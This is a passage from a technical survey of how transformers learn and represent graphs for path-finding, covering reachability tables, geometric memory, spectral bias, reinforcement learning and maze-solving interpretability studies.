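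$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W^M_{i,k}}=\sum_j\Big(N_{i,j}\,p(k\mid i,j)-N_{i,j,k}\Big).$$

This is the number of steps from $i$ to $k$ that the model predicts over the training data, minus the number that really occur. Gradient descent lowers the weight when the prediction is too high and raises it when the prediction is too low, which leads to three possible outcomes:

- If no training trip leaves $i$, the gradient is always zero and the weight keeps its starting value.
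- If trips leave $i$ but never go to $k$, the gradient is always positive, so the weight keeps falling.
- If some trip goes from $i$ to $k$, the gradient becomes negative once the weight is low enough, which stops it from falling indefinitely.

Over time, $W^M$ separates the connections that occur in training from those that don't. The gradient for $W^V_{j,k}$ has the same form but sums over current places instead of targets. $W^V$ therefore separates the places entered on training trips to $j$ from the rest.

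### Connections that follow only by joining paths

Wang and colleagues call the second pattern observed reachability. They set $R^{\text{obs}}_{t,k}=1$ if some training path with target $t$ contains $k$ anywhere after its source. Observed reachability covers much less than true reachability. It omits $k$ if $k$ only starts trips to $t$, because $k$ is then never the next place to predict. It also omits $k$ if $k$ comes before $t$ only on trips to other targets, because training updates only the row for the stated target. Finally, it omits $k$ if reaching $t$ from $k$ requires joining parts of different training paths.

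This example uses a new graph, unrelated to the six-corner town, with one-way connections. The training paths are A–B–C, C–D and A–E–F, which the model sees as "A C A B C", "C D C D" and "A F A E F". The model must then produce a path from A to D. The only valid route is A–B–C–D, so the step after A must be B rather than E.

Both exits from A occur in training, so $W^M$ gives both a high score. Row D of $W^V$ is trained only on the step from C to D, so it gives a high score only to D. If all the weights start at zero, B and E have equal scores throughout training. This is because swapping B with E and C with F leaves the training steps from A, B and E unchanged, and the step from C to D affects the scores of B and E equally. The model can therefore only pick between them at random. It may even output D, because D's high target score can outweigh the lack of a connection from A.

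The training loss does not push the model to do better. It contains a term only for combinations of current place and target that occur in the data, and no training trip to D passes through A, so a wrong guess at A on the way to D does not raise the loss. Training even pushes the model away from the right answer, because the only step in trips to D starts at C, where B is a wrong next place. Each update lowers the weight $W^V_{D,B}$, although B does lead to D.

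The problem is not peculiar to the simplified model. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, let the scores depend on the current place and the target in any way at all. They proved that the loss is then lowest when

$$p(k\mid i,j)=\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{N_{i,j}}$$

for every combination of $i$ and $j$ in the training data. For any other combination, all probabilities are equally good. What a model does there depends on its architecture and on how training happens to proceed. A different objective can change this, and *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that predicting a second step ahead lets a model learn some reachability that no training path shows directly.

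### Reading the tables from trained models

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on complete transformers, with the normalisation steps and the usual MLP restored. They generated random graphs of 100 to 500 places and put about half of the reachable pairs in the training set, along with every directly connected pair. Each training pair supplied 20 random paths. The models had one to six layers, one to six attention heads, and vectors of 120 numbers.

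On graphs of 100 and 200 places, the models wrote valid paths for more than 95% of new pairs of places. With 300 places the figure was 91% to 95%, and with 400 or 500 it was mostly between 80% and 90%. Adding attention heads made little difference. Adding layers helped slightly on the larger graphs, but six layers were hardly better than three.

The length of the vectors seems to matter more. A model whose vectors have 120 numbers can't store 500 independent rows without some overlap, the same kind of crowding as in the taxi model. Later results support this explanation. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a one-layer model with two heads and vectors of 384 numbers wrote a valid path at the first attempt more than 90% of the time at every graph size tested.

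Wang and colleagues looked for the two tables in the models with one layer and one head. Attention in these models fell almost entirely on the target, as the simplified version assumes, especially on the smaller graphs. To recover the counterpart of $W^M$, they passed each place's vector alone through the MLP and the output step and recorded the resulting score for every possible next place. For the counterpart of $W^V$, they did the same with the vector that attention supplies for each target. This method treats the MLP's response to a place and a target together as the sum of its responses to each. That is only approximately true, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.93 between the sum and the real output.

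On the 100-place graph, the first table closely matches the adjacency matrix, with large entries at nearly all the real connections and few elsewhere. The match is less exact on larger graphs, but still clear. In the second table, average weights on the 100- and 200-place graphs are high for places with observed reachability. Places that can reach the target only in ways the training paths didn't record have almost the same average weights as places that can't reach it at all. The theory predicts this gap between observed and unobserved reachability. The evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the model's own weights, without a trained probe.

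The gap also appears in the routes. Wang and colleagues gave each test pair a degree, which measures how much joining it requires. A pair has degree 0 if observed reachability links the source to the target, and degree 1 if it links one of the source's exits to the target. It has degree 2 if one of the exits, paired with the target, has degree 1, and so on. In the example above, the trip from A to D has degree 3. Accuracy was usually much lower for pairs of degree 2 or more, even in models with six layers and six heads. The high overall scores on small graphs don't reflect this weakness, presumably because few test pairs in those graphs have degree 2 or more.

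The researchers found the same two tables in a model trained on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking coloured blocks. With four blocks there are 73 possible arrangements, and legal moves connect them into a graph. After training on paths between 80% of the pairs of arrangements, models solved nearly all the others. The weights also reproduced a gap in the training data. Training paths never passed through any of 24 arrangements on the way to another, although every arrangement can reach every other. These are probably the 24 ways to stack all four blocks in one tower, since the only way out of such a tower is to undo the move that completed it, and the training paths had no loops. But none of the test pairs had degree 2 or more, so the near-perfect score doesn't measure the ability to join paths.

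### How far this goes beyond memorising transitions

A model of this kind can combine a connection from one training path with a destination from another. Suppose the training data in the example also include the path G–C–D. C now has observed reachability to D, because it lies on a path to D after the source. On a trip from B to D, the model will choose C, since C is both an exit from B and a place on the way to D. B and D never appeared on the same training path, so a memoriser that looked up the next step for this combination of current place and target would find nothing.

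The model can't do the same one step further back. On a trip from A to D, it still has to guess between B and E, because no training trip to D has entered B. A human given the same four paths would easily join them.

By the standard used for the taxi model, the first table counts as a simple internal map, because it records which places connect and the model uses it at every step. But the model never computes where a series of connections leads. It looks that up in the second table, which is closer to a record of past trips. On this account, the model therefore does little more than memorise transitions and combine the two tables.

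The taxi model also has to choose among legal exits, and its goal compass serves the same purpose as the second table. Any two corners of Manhattan have a bearing between them, so the compass can cover pairs that never occurred together in training. Random graphs have no such geography. A model might therefore fill in missing reachability much better on some graphs than on others, depending on whether it can place the nodes in a space where a node's position predicts which others it can reach.

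### Graphs that fit into a small space

In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found signs of such a space. They trained small transformers on graphs of 200 places, again with one-way connections and no loops, and included every connection in the training data. The task was to determine whether a path exists between two places. One version of the model answered directly, while the other wrote out a path first.

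The model gave better answers when it wrote out the path, and the advantage was larger on graphs with ten layers of 20 places, where each connection leads to the next layer and trips are longer. Khona and colleagues then limited the training trips to fewer than $\Delta$ layers and tested pairs of places at least $\Delta$ layers apart. Writing out the path helped more when $\Delta$ was smaller. They attribute this to stitching, in which the model joins pieces of different training paths one step at a time.

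This experiment is a hard case for Wang and colleagues' theory. If no training trip spans $\Delta$ layers, the places with observed reachability to a target are at most $\Delta-2$ layers from it. Every test pair then has degree 2 or more, so the theory predicts that the model will often have to guess. The model is more accurate when it writes out a path, which suggests that it guesses less often than predicted. But the experiment measured accuracy on a yes-or-no question, not the share of written paths that were valid. The graphs also seem to have had few exits per place, so a guess would often have been right.

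The most revealing part of the study concerns the mechanism. Khona and colleagues reduced the model to a single attention layer with no MLP, and found that its attention fell on the goal and the current place. They then imitated it with a simple rule. If $v_g$ and $v_i$ are the vectors that attention reads from the goal and the current place, and $e_k$ is the embedding of a possible next place, the rule picks the $k$ with the largest value of

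$$e_k\cdot(v_g+v_i).$$

On 500 new pairs, the rule was right 99.8% of the time and the trained model 99.6%. Over 75% of the paths they produced were identical.

This is a sum of a term for the current place and a term for the target, as in the simplified model of Wang and colleagues, but each entry of the target table is now an inner product, $e_k\cdot v_g$, which on average falls as the distance from $k$ to the goal grows. The model therefore tends to move to places near the goal, which also explains why its paths are shorter than the average path in the graph. Khona and colleagues found that vectors of about 20 numbers were enough for the model to handle all the new pairs.

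With so few numbers per place, the model can't set the 40,000 entries of a 200-by-200 table independently, so learning about some pairs must also affect its scores for others. This could fill some of the gaps in observed reachability. Wang and colleagues used vectors of 120 numbers on graphs as small as 100 places, so those models had room to store every row separately. That may be why their unobserved entries stayed low. The 99.8% score can't confirm this explanation, because the training data included every connection and all the paths between a fifth of the connected pairs, so most of the new pairs probably needed little joining.

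Khona and colleagues' model learned in the same order as the taxi model. They separated missteps, which use a connection that doesn't exist, from planning failures, which follow real connections but don't end at the goal. Their model learned to avoid missteps first and began to reach its goals reliably only from about the 200th training update.

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, tested more directly how the shape of a graph affects this kind of inference. They trained transformers on pairs of places labeled with whether a path leads from the first place to the second, then had them label new pairs. In a grid graph, every place has coordinates, and $u$ can reach $v$ exactly when each of $v$'s coordinates is at least as large as the matching coordinate of $u$. A model that discovers the coordinates can therefore label any pair, even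 if it has seen little of the connections between the two places.

The models did well on grids with few dimensions, did less well as the number of dimensions grew, and struggled with graphs made of many separate chains. So transformers can infer reachability that is not given in any training example, at least when the places have a simple arrangement that makes it easy to determine. However, the study used labelled pairs instead of paths, and some pairs were explicitly labelled as not connected, which is information that ordinary trajectories never provide.

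Roy and Saparov explain the failures by saying that separate chains don't fit as easily into a space with few dimensions, but that can't be the whole reason, because two dimensions are enough for any number of chains. If each chain has $L$ places, place $i$ of chain $c$ can have the coordinates $(cL+i,\,-cL+i)$. Places in the same chain are then in the right order, and between places in different chains, one coordinate always goes up while the other goes down. The models presumably fail because training doesn't find this arrangement.

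### Learning from attempts instead of records

Reinforcement learning is another way to fill the gaps. The model writes its own routes and receives a reward that depends on how they turn out. The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues compares two methods with ordinary next-token training.

Policy gradient makes rewarded routes more likely. If a correct route earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the policy-gradient loss is the same as the loss for next-token training on the model's own correct routes. Any advantage must therefore come from the new routes the model finds. In the example, a model that practises the trip from A to D will eventually choose B by luck and reach D. The successful route then acts as a training path, and B and C gain observed reachability to D.

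In an experiment on a 100-place graph, policy gradient improved accuracy on new pairs of places, while further training on the original paths reduced it. But under policy gradient the model's routes kept getting less varied, even after it had solved every training pair. By the end, it wrote only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs had begun to fall.

Q-learning treats each score as an estimate of future reward. It adjusts the score of a move towards the immediate reward plus the highest score available at the next place. Suppose a model earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 whenever it uses a connection that doesn't exist. On trips to D, the move from C to D has a value of 1. The move from B to C earns nothing immediately, but its value is also 1 because the best move from C is worth 1. The same reasoning gives 1 for the move from A to B. The move from A to E is worth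 only 0, because the model's best option from E is to jump to D eventually, which earns 1 and loses 1. At A, the values therefore favour moving to B.

Wang and colleagues proved that, with these rewards and enough exploration, the score for moving from $i$ to $k$ on a trip to $j$ converges to

$$A_{i,k}+R_{j,k}-1,$$

where $R$ is true reachability. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) describes the general principle: methods of this family can find paths between places that never occurred together in training, because they recombine pieces of different trajectories. In the experiments, Q-learning also did clearly better than policy gradient on new pairs.

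Q-learning receives much more information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rule. The proof requires the model to keep trying every combination of target, current place and next place, and requires something to check whether each connection exists, but a record of past trips provides neither. When the model was rewarded only for completing a valid path, its scores lost all information about the graph and accuracy fell almost to zero.

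Feng and colleagues added information about errors in a simpler way. Half of their training sequences contained a valid partial path, then one step along a connection that doesn't exist, then a special abort token. They computed the loss on these sequences only at the abort token, so the model learned to flag bad steps without learning to make them.

Recognising a bad step requires more than a sum of separate terms. In the example, A–B and C–D are connections, while A–D and C–B are not. If the model judged a step by adding a score $f$ for the previous place and a score $g$ for the current one, then

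$$[f(A)+g(B)]+[f(C)+g(D)]=[f(A)+g(D)]+[f(C)+g(B)].$$

The two real connections have the same total as the two false ones, so no threshold can separate them. Feng and colleagues constructed a one-layer solution that uses a second attention head. This head fetches the previous place's row of the adjacency matrix, and the MLP checks whether that row includes the current place.

Trained models seem to do something similar. After a false step, models with vectors of 384 numbers gave the abort token an average probability of 0.987. This fell to 0.008 when the researchers blocked attention to the previous place, and to 0.001 when they replaced that place with one that made the step legal. These interventions show that the model checks the latest step against stored connections, which is stronger evidence that it uses those connections than a match between its weights and an adjacency matrix. But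 these models were trained on marked errors, and training only on correct paths would not push a model to develop this check.

The abort token also lets a program outside the model discard a failed route and start again. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $\pi$, the chance of success within $K$ attempts is $1-(1-\pi)^K$. A model that has to guess between B and E might succeed half the time, which would give it a 97% chance within five attempts. On the random graphs, the program also rejected routes that ended in the wrong place. Retrying with the abort token gave valid routes for 98.9% to 99.7% of pairs, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% for models without the token, and took fewer than 1.1 attempts on average. Retries compensate for missing reachability information without adding it to the weights, so the model will face the same guess on the next trip from A to D.

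## Can memorising single connections reveal the layout of the whole graph?

According to Wang and colleagues' theory, a model that has seen the paths A–B–C and C–D can only guess that B is the way from A to D. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) report models that make much longer inferences. After learning a graph from single connections, these models could name the first step of a route they had never seen as a whole. The proposed explanation is that the network stores the connections as a layout instead of a list.

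### A list of connections or a layout of places

Suppose the training data consist of pairs such as "B C", each recording one connection. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of place $u$, the vector the network uses to represent it, and let $f(u)[v]$ be the score the network gives to $v$ as the next place after $u$.

In an *associative memory*, the embeddings are arbitrary codes and a separate weight matrix $W$ lists the connections:

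$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W=\sum_{(a,b)}\Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^{\top},$$

where the sum runs over all connections from $a$ to $b$. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(a)$ is close to 0 unless $a$ is $u$. If the vectors have length 1, the score is therefore about 1 when a connection leads from $u$ to $v$ and about 0 otherwise. Two places that are two steps apart get the same score as two places that are fifty steps apart.

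A *geometric memory* needs no list. In its simplest form, the score is the inner product of two embeddings,

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v),$$

and training arranges the embeddings so that the score reflects how close the places are in the graph, even if they never occurred together. The small model of Khona and colleagues, which preferred places near the goal, worked in much this way. Noroozizadeh and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include layouts in other layers and layouts that only a probe can read. They also concede that nobody yet knows how to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

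### Finding the right arm of a star

Their main test uses a star-shaped graph, in which many separate arms of equal length meet at a centre:

```
         a1 --- a2 --- a3 --- a4
        /
centre --- b1 --- b2 --- b3 --- b4
        \
         c1 --- c2 --- c3 --- c4
```

The training data list every connection in the graph in both directions, as pairs such as "c3 c4" and "c4 c3". They also give complete routes for 75% of the arms. In these, the prompt names the outer end of an arm, and the answer is the path to it from the centre. The model is then tested on the remaining arms. If arm c is one of them, each of its connections is in the training data, but no training sequence contains both c1 and c4.

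When a model is given c4, the hard part is naming c1, because that requires finding the right arm. Each later place is the next one outwards, so a model could learn those steps without learning to find the arm. Noroozizadeh and colleagues therefore also trained models with only the first step counting towards the loss.

On graphs of up to 50,000 places, the models still named the first step on unseen arms with up to 100% accuracy. The paths in the harder tests were 6 to 10 steps long. Accuracy was lower on the hardest graphs but far above chance, which is 1 in 10,000 for a graph with 10,000 arms. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded. By contrast, when a star graph is described in the prompt, next-token training fails even if the graph is tiny.

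### Why chained lookups should be hard to learn

With an associative memory, finding c1 from c4 takes a chain of three lookups, from c4 to c3, c3 to c2, and c2 to c1. A transformer has enough layers to carry out this chain, but training has to find it. If the network could do any of $k$ operations at each of $\ell$ steps, there would be $k^{\ell}$ possible chains. A chain with one wrong step ends at the wrong node and does no better than a random guess, so the loss provides almost no information about which step to change.

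This argument is not a proof, because most theoretical results of this kind show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which is only weak evidence about any particular function. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested the idea more directly by freezing the embeddings at arbitrary values and training the rest of the transformer. This model failed to learn the task in 50,000 passes through the data, while ordinary models made clear progress after a couple of thousand.

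A geometric memory makes the chain unnecessary. If all the places on an arm have similar embeddings, the model can compare the embedding of c4 with those of the centre's neighbours and choose the most similar one. In the trained model, the embedding of an arm's outer end is more similar to that of the first place on the same arm than to those of the first places on other arms. This holds even for arms whose full paths the model was not trained on.

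This is good evidence that the model uses the layout, but it is weaker than the evidence from the interventions on the taxi model. Freezing the embeddings shows that the model needs to be able to change them. A more direct test of the explanation would be to swap the parts of two embeddings that identify their arms and check whether the model then picks the other arm.

### Four explanations that fall short

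Training produces a layout even though a list of connections would fit the pairs equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider four plausible reasons for this and argue against each.

Nodes in the same arm also developed similar embeddings when the researchers trained the model only on single connections, so this organisation doesn't depend on training with complete routes. When they then trained such a model on the first-step task, it reached high accuracy on unseen arms, but that accuracy soon collapsed as training continued.

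**Limited capacity** doesn't seem to explain why the network learns a layout instead of a list of connections. In theory, a layer that works with vectors of $m$ numbers can store about $m^2$ connections. With $m=384$ that is roughly 147,000, more than the 100,000 needed for a star with 50,000 places and two-way connections. In experiments on small graphs, a network with frozen embeddings and one trainable layer could learn every connection. A layout also appeared in a very wide network trained without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorisation.

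The network does not always form a layout, though. On a ring of 15 places, with a low learning rate, it formed one when the embeddings had small starting values (a standard deviation of 0.02), but learned only a list of connections when the standard deviation was 1. With these larger starting values, the network formed a layout if the learning rate was much higher or weight decay was strong.

Training seems to find the list of connections before it finds the layout, so the layout is probably not learned because it is easier to find. On a small star graph, the list formed in about 2 training steps and the layout in about 100. These numbers come from different runs, so the ratio of 50 to 1 is not a like-for-like comparison. The list formed in a network with frozen embeddings and a learning rate of 0.1, which was too high for a good layout to form when the embeddings were free to change. The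 order in which they formed is more credible, because other studies have found that networks fit single facts long before they can combine them.

Training often favours simple solutions, but for sparse graphs a layout is hardly simpler than a list of connections. A list needs about $\log_2 n$ bits for each connection in a graph of $n$ places. A layout needs a position for each place, and a ring has as many places as connections. On a ring of 1,000 places, a rough count gives 10 bits per place for a one-way list, 20 for a two-way list, and 18 for a layout on a circle. The sizes of the weights also differ by a factor of two at most. That factor can't fully explain why models learn layouts, since small graphs produced layouts even with one-way connections. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether a subtler measure of simplicity would favour the layout.

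Storing facts in embeddings doesn't always produce a map, either. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer transformer that memorises random pairings of subjects with attributes. They proved that embeddings whose length grows only logarithmically can hold these facts, with a small MLP selecting the requested attribute. This storage is also geometric, but random pairings have no overall layout to discover.

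### How a ring becomes a circle

To see where a layout could come from, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed everything between the embeddings and the output. The score in this two-layer model is just $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, so there is no matrix $W$ to store a list of connections.

Take a ring of six places with two-way connections. An eigenvector of its adjacency matrix assigns a number to each place so that the sum over a place's two neighbours is always the same multiple of the place's own number. That multiple is the eigenvalue. Put the six places at angles of 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, and assign each the cosine of its angle $\theta$. The neighbours' numbers add up to

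$$\cos(\theta-60^\circ)+\cos(\theta+60^\circ)=2\cos 60^\circ\cos\theta=\cos\theta,$$

so this is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The sines form another. Used together as coordinates, the two eigenvectors place the ring on a circle.

The other four eigenvectors are less useful as coordinates. One gives every place the same number and has eigenvalue 2. Two have eigenvalue −1 and vary twice as fast around the ring. The last alternates between +1 and −1 and has eigenvalue −2. Adding up the contributions of all six reproduces the adjacency matrix exactly, while the circle's two contributions alone give quite different scores:

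| Steps between two places | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six eigenvectors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The two circle eigenvectors | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.33 |

Unlike the full matrix, the circle distinguishes places two steps apart from places three steps apart, although neither kind of pair occurs in the training data. Discarding the detail about individual connections has exposed the overall layout.

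Training seems to do this discarding by itself. Let the rows of $V$ be the embeddings, $P$ the model's predicted probabilities and $T$ the true ones. With learning rate $\eta$, each update is

$$\Delta V=\eta\,C\,V,\qquad C=(T-P)+(T-P)^{\top}.$$

If the embeddings start out long and nearly at right angles, each place at first predicts itself, so $P$ is close to the identity matrix $I$. On the ring, $C$ is then the adjacency matrix minus $2I$, and its eigenvalues are 0 for the uniform pattern, −1 for the circle, −3 for the faster patterns and −4 for the alternating one. Patterns with negative eigenvalues shrink, so the patterns that vary quickly around the ring fade three or four times as fast as the circle. As the embeddings of neighbouring places become more alike, the predictions spread out and the circle stops shrinking. The uniform pattern also remains, but it adds the same amount to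 every score.

On the six-place ring, this process converges to probabilities of about 39% for staying put, 22% for moving to each neighbour, 7% for each place two steps away, and 4% for the opposite place. The probabilities fall with distance, but they are poor predictions because the model gives the highest probability to staying put, which never happens in the data.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the preference for slowly varying eigenvectors a spectral bias. They observed it in models whose embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the number of places in the graphs, so a lack of space did not force the result. The embeddings of a ring still used only two dimensions. They offer a partial argument for why this happens, not a proof, and it covers only a model that cannot store a list.

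Deeper models can store the connections as a list or as a layout. Their layouts resemble those of the two-layer model but are less tidy, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute to a mixture of the two. The taxi model may be similar, since its directions for intersections reflect both location and legal exits.

A deeper network can also correct the tendency to stay put by using the alternating eigenvector with a negative sign, which lowers each place's score for itself and raises its neighbours' scores. As a side effect, neighbours lie far apart and places two steps apart lie close together. Adding pairs such as "B B" to the training data usually removes this zigzag.

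Such pairs can also matter for reasoning. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), a model learns separately that $a$ leads to $b$ and that $b$ leads to $c$, and must then infer where two steps from $a$ lead. The training data include examples that map $b$ to itself. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves for a simplified model that these examples align the vectors of $a$ and $b$ and enable the two-step inference. Without them, the vectors stay nearly at right angles and the inference fails, even though the model has learned both single steps.

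### Graphs that a transformer stores without a layout

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) provide stronger evidence that layouts depend on the data. They trained eight-layer transformers on graphs of 60 places until the top prediction was a correct next place more than 99.9% of the time. They then used rank correlation to compare the distances between the places' final vectors with the number of steps between the places. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put all pairs of places in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

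| Graph | Trained on single steps | Trained on eight-place walks |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| One-way ring | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Random, three connections per place | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The small-world graph starts as a ring in which each place connects to its four nearest neighbours, and then a fifth of the connections move to random places.

The ring's score is misleading because even a perfect circle would score about 0. Its distances run only one way around the ring, so the place just behind is 59 steps away. But another measurement confirms that there was no circle, because neighbours on the ring were 89% to 96% as far apart as the average pair, depending on the model's width and loss. On a perfect circle of 60 places, they would be about 8% as far apart. The chain's score doesn't have this problem, since a straight line would score 1.

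Changing the architecture made little difference. On the small-world graph, a network without attention scored 0.57, and a single linear layer on top of the embeddings scored 0.55. On the chain, no architecture scored above 0.04. Width mattered on the random graph with three connections per place, where the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.28 as the vectors grew from 32 to 256 numbers. Limited space therefore encourages a layout on some graphs, though a layout can form without it.

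Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences to symmetry. They argue that when many places are interchangeable, training doesn't favour any one arrangement. Their data fit this explanation only loosely. The small-world graph scores 0.56 even before any connections are moved, when it is a highly symmetrical ring, and the one-way chain scores almost 0 despite having no symmetry.

Shared neighbours seem a better explanation, and Reddy and colleagues also point to overlapping sets of next places. In the small-world graph, nearby places have many of the same neighbours, so the model learns to make similar predictions from them and their vectors become similar. No two places on a one-way chain have the same next place. The pairs that map $b$ to itself also fit this explanation, because they give $a$ and $b$ the same next item.

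This account can't explain every result. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found layouts on small graphs even with one-way connections, while Reddy and colleagues found chains and rings far behind the other graphs even with two-way connections. The experiments differ in the number of places, the depth of the networks and the training settings. Starting values and learning rate decided the outcome on the 15-place ring, so they may also explain this conflict, but nobody has run the two designs under matching conditions.

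### Why did earlier models fail to join paths?

The star results look incompatible with those of Wang and colleagues. By their measure, a trip from the centre to c4 on an unseen arm has degree 4, and their models already did much worse on most trips of degree 2. Their theory predicts that a model could only guess which of the arms to take.

Part of the conflict comes from the theory's assumptions. The simplified model behind it gives every place its own fixed coordinate, so it is an associative memory by construction and can't form a layout. The same is true of a small experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained this model only on one-step paths and found that it inferred no further reachability. But their full transformers had trainable embeddings, so the rest of the difference must lie elsewhere. There are several candidates:

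| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Tested as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of connections | One way | Both ways | Yes, on stars |
| Single connections | One-step trips that name the target | Bare pairs | No |
| Shape of the graph | Random, without loops | Star with separate arms | Partly, on branching stars |
| Pause tokens | None | 5 to 10 | Yes, for speed of learning |

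The evidence is strongest for including reversed connections in training. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on large stars with only outward connections, the models failed to find paths in either direction. With only inward connections, they could trace some paths from the outer end back to the centre, which requires no planning, but they needed both directions to produce the outward path. The researchers don't know whether the missing direction harms the layout itself or the model's ability to retrieve information from it.

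Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect a different cause, which is that the earlier models saw only paths and never memorised single connections. This can't be quite right, because Wang and colleagues included a one-step trip for every connection. The format may still matter. A trip from B to C appears as "B C B C", so the model can predict the last item by copying the target, which it can't do with the bare pair "B C". Neither group has tried both formats on the same graph.

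The star's shape also makes the task easier, because only the first step requires a decision. In a harder version, every place on the way outwards connects to two places further out. Transformers still beat chance, but they did much worse when the test paths lay in branches with no training paths. Even these graphs have only one route to each place, unlike the random graphs of Wang and colleagues.

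Pause tokens are dummy tokens placed after the prompt to give the model extra computation before it answers. Adding more of them made the star models learn faster, but that doesn't show that the models needed them or that the earlier failures happened because they were missing.

Training a model to predict a second step ahead has also helped, in a setting close to that of Wang and colleagues. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* explains that if the model has learned that $k$ connects to $k'$ and that $k'$ leads to a target, the second prediction helps it learn that $k$ leads to the target too. This training also risks teaching the model false connections like those Zhong and colleagues found, but the experiments suggest that the benefit outweighs the risk.

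Transformers can therefore learn more from single connections than the earlier theory allowed, but the evidence for long inferences comes from graphs where each place has only one route from the centre. To test whether reversed pairs also work when many routes cross, researchers could add them to the random graphs of Wang and colleagues and score the trips by degree.

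## How do models find paths when the graph is given in the prompt?

The models discussed so far each learned one graph during training and stored it in their weights. A model can also be given a graph in its prompt, usually as a list of connections, and asked to find a path through it. If every problem uses a new graph, a map stored in the weights doesn't help, and the model has to build a representation in its activations that lasts only for that prompt. Success on unseen graphs is therefore evidence that the model has learned a procedure for finding paths. It is little evidence about whether a model can learn a map from trajectories, because the prompt already lists every connection.

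Embeddings also become much less useful when researchers reshuffle the labels for each problem. In a fixed town, B always has the same neighbours, so training can give B a vector that reflects them. With reshuffled labels, B may be next to C in one graph and far from it in the next, so no fixed arrangement of the label vectors can help the model find paths.

### Mazes written as lists

Mazes are a mixed case, because the grid of cells stays the same while the walls change from maze to maze. The model therefore has to take the open passages from the prompt. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences that list a maze's connections in random order, then its origin and target, and finally the shortest path. The cells' embeddings came to reflect the fixed grid, at least over short distances.

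The best model, with about 9.6 million weights, gave exactly the right path in 82.4% of new six-by-six mazes without loops. It reached the target in 99.2% of them, but only 84.0% of its paths did not cross walls, so at least 15% of the paths reached the target by crossing a wall.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested whether the model represented the maze by training one linear probe for each side of each cell on the model's activity at the last token of the prompt. By the second layer, the probes could reconstruct more than 90% of the walls from this single vector, though the figure is somewhat inflated because the outer walls are always there. Some other models solved mazes well even though linear probes couldn't decode a map from their activity. In a smaller model of this kind, one attention head still attended mainly to cells one step away through the maze and very little to neighbouring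 cells behind a wall. All of this evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't edit the activity.

### Adding and removing a passage

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) made such edits in two six-layer models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The models differ mainly in how they encode a token's position. Stan learned a separate vector for each position, while Terry used rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens.

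Each connection in the prompt is four tokens: a cell, a connector, another cell and a semicolon. In the first layer, certain attention heads at each semicolon attend to the two cells, one and three tokens back. They copy both cells into the semicolon's vector, which then represents the whole connection. All four of Terry's first-layer heads and three of Stan's eight do this. Stan's heads divide the cells roughly like the colours of a chessboard. Neighbouring cells always have opposite colours, so the heads can collect both ends of a connection.

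The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activity vector from a few features in a large set. It can separate features that a model has packed into overlapping directions. In Terry, each connection had a single feature, while in Stan it had a connection-specific feature combined with a general one for semicolons. The features agreed with the attention patterns, since replacing a head's output at a semicolon with its average from mazes without that connection changed the connection's features.

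Spies and colleagues added a connection by switching its feature on at every semicolon, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. An edit succeeded if the model then behaved as though it had been given the altered maze. They tried 200 examples for each connection, and additions succeeded more often than removals. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did.

However, Stan's failed removals are poor evidence for this difference. A removal test needs a prompt that contains the extra connection, and Stan can't handle prompts with more connections than it saw in training. The comparison therefore depends on Terry's results. One possible reason removals are harder is that the prompt still contains the two cells' names, so later layers might recover the connection from there.

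Stan's additions of an extra connection to the model's activity sometimes worked, even though writing that connection into the prompt would have made the model fail. The model therefore seems to be limited at least partly by its ability to read longer prompts, rather than by its ability to use more connections.

These edits test the map itself by changing which connections it contains, whereas Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's encoded location. The model's route sometimes changed to match the edited connections. The maze studies still don't explain how later layers turn a set of connections into a path.

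### Measuring distances between streets

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) looked for that step in two-layer transformers that learned to write shortest paths through two-way graphs of 3 to 10 places. They reshuffled the labels and the order of the connections each time, and tested the models on graphs with shapes that never occurred in training. The two-layer model gave a shortest path 99.42% of the time, while one-layer models couldn't learn the task.

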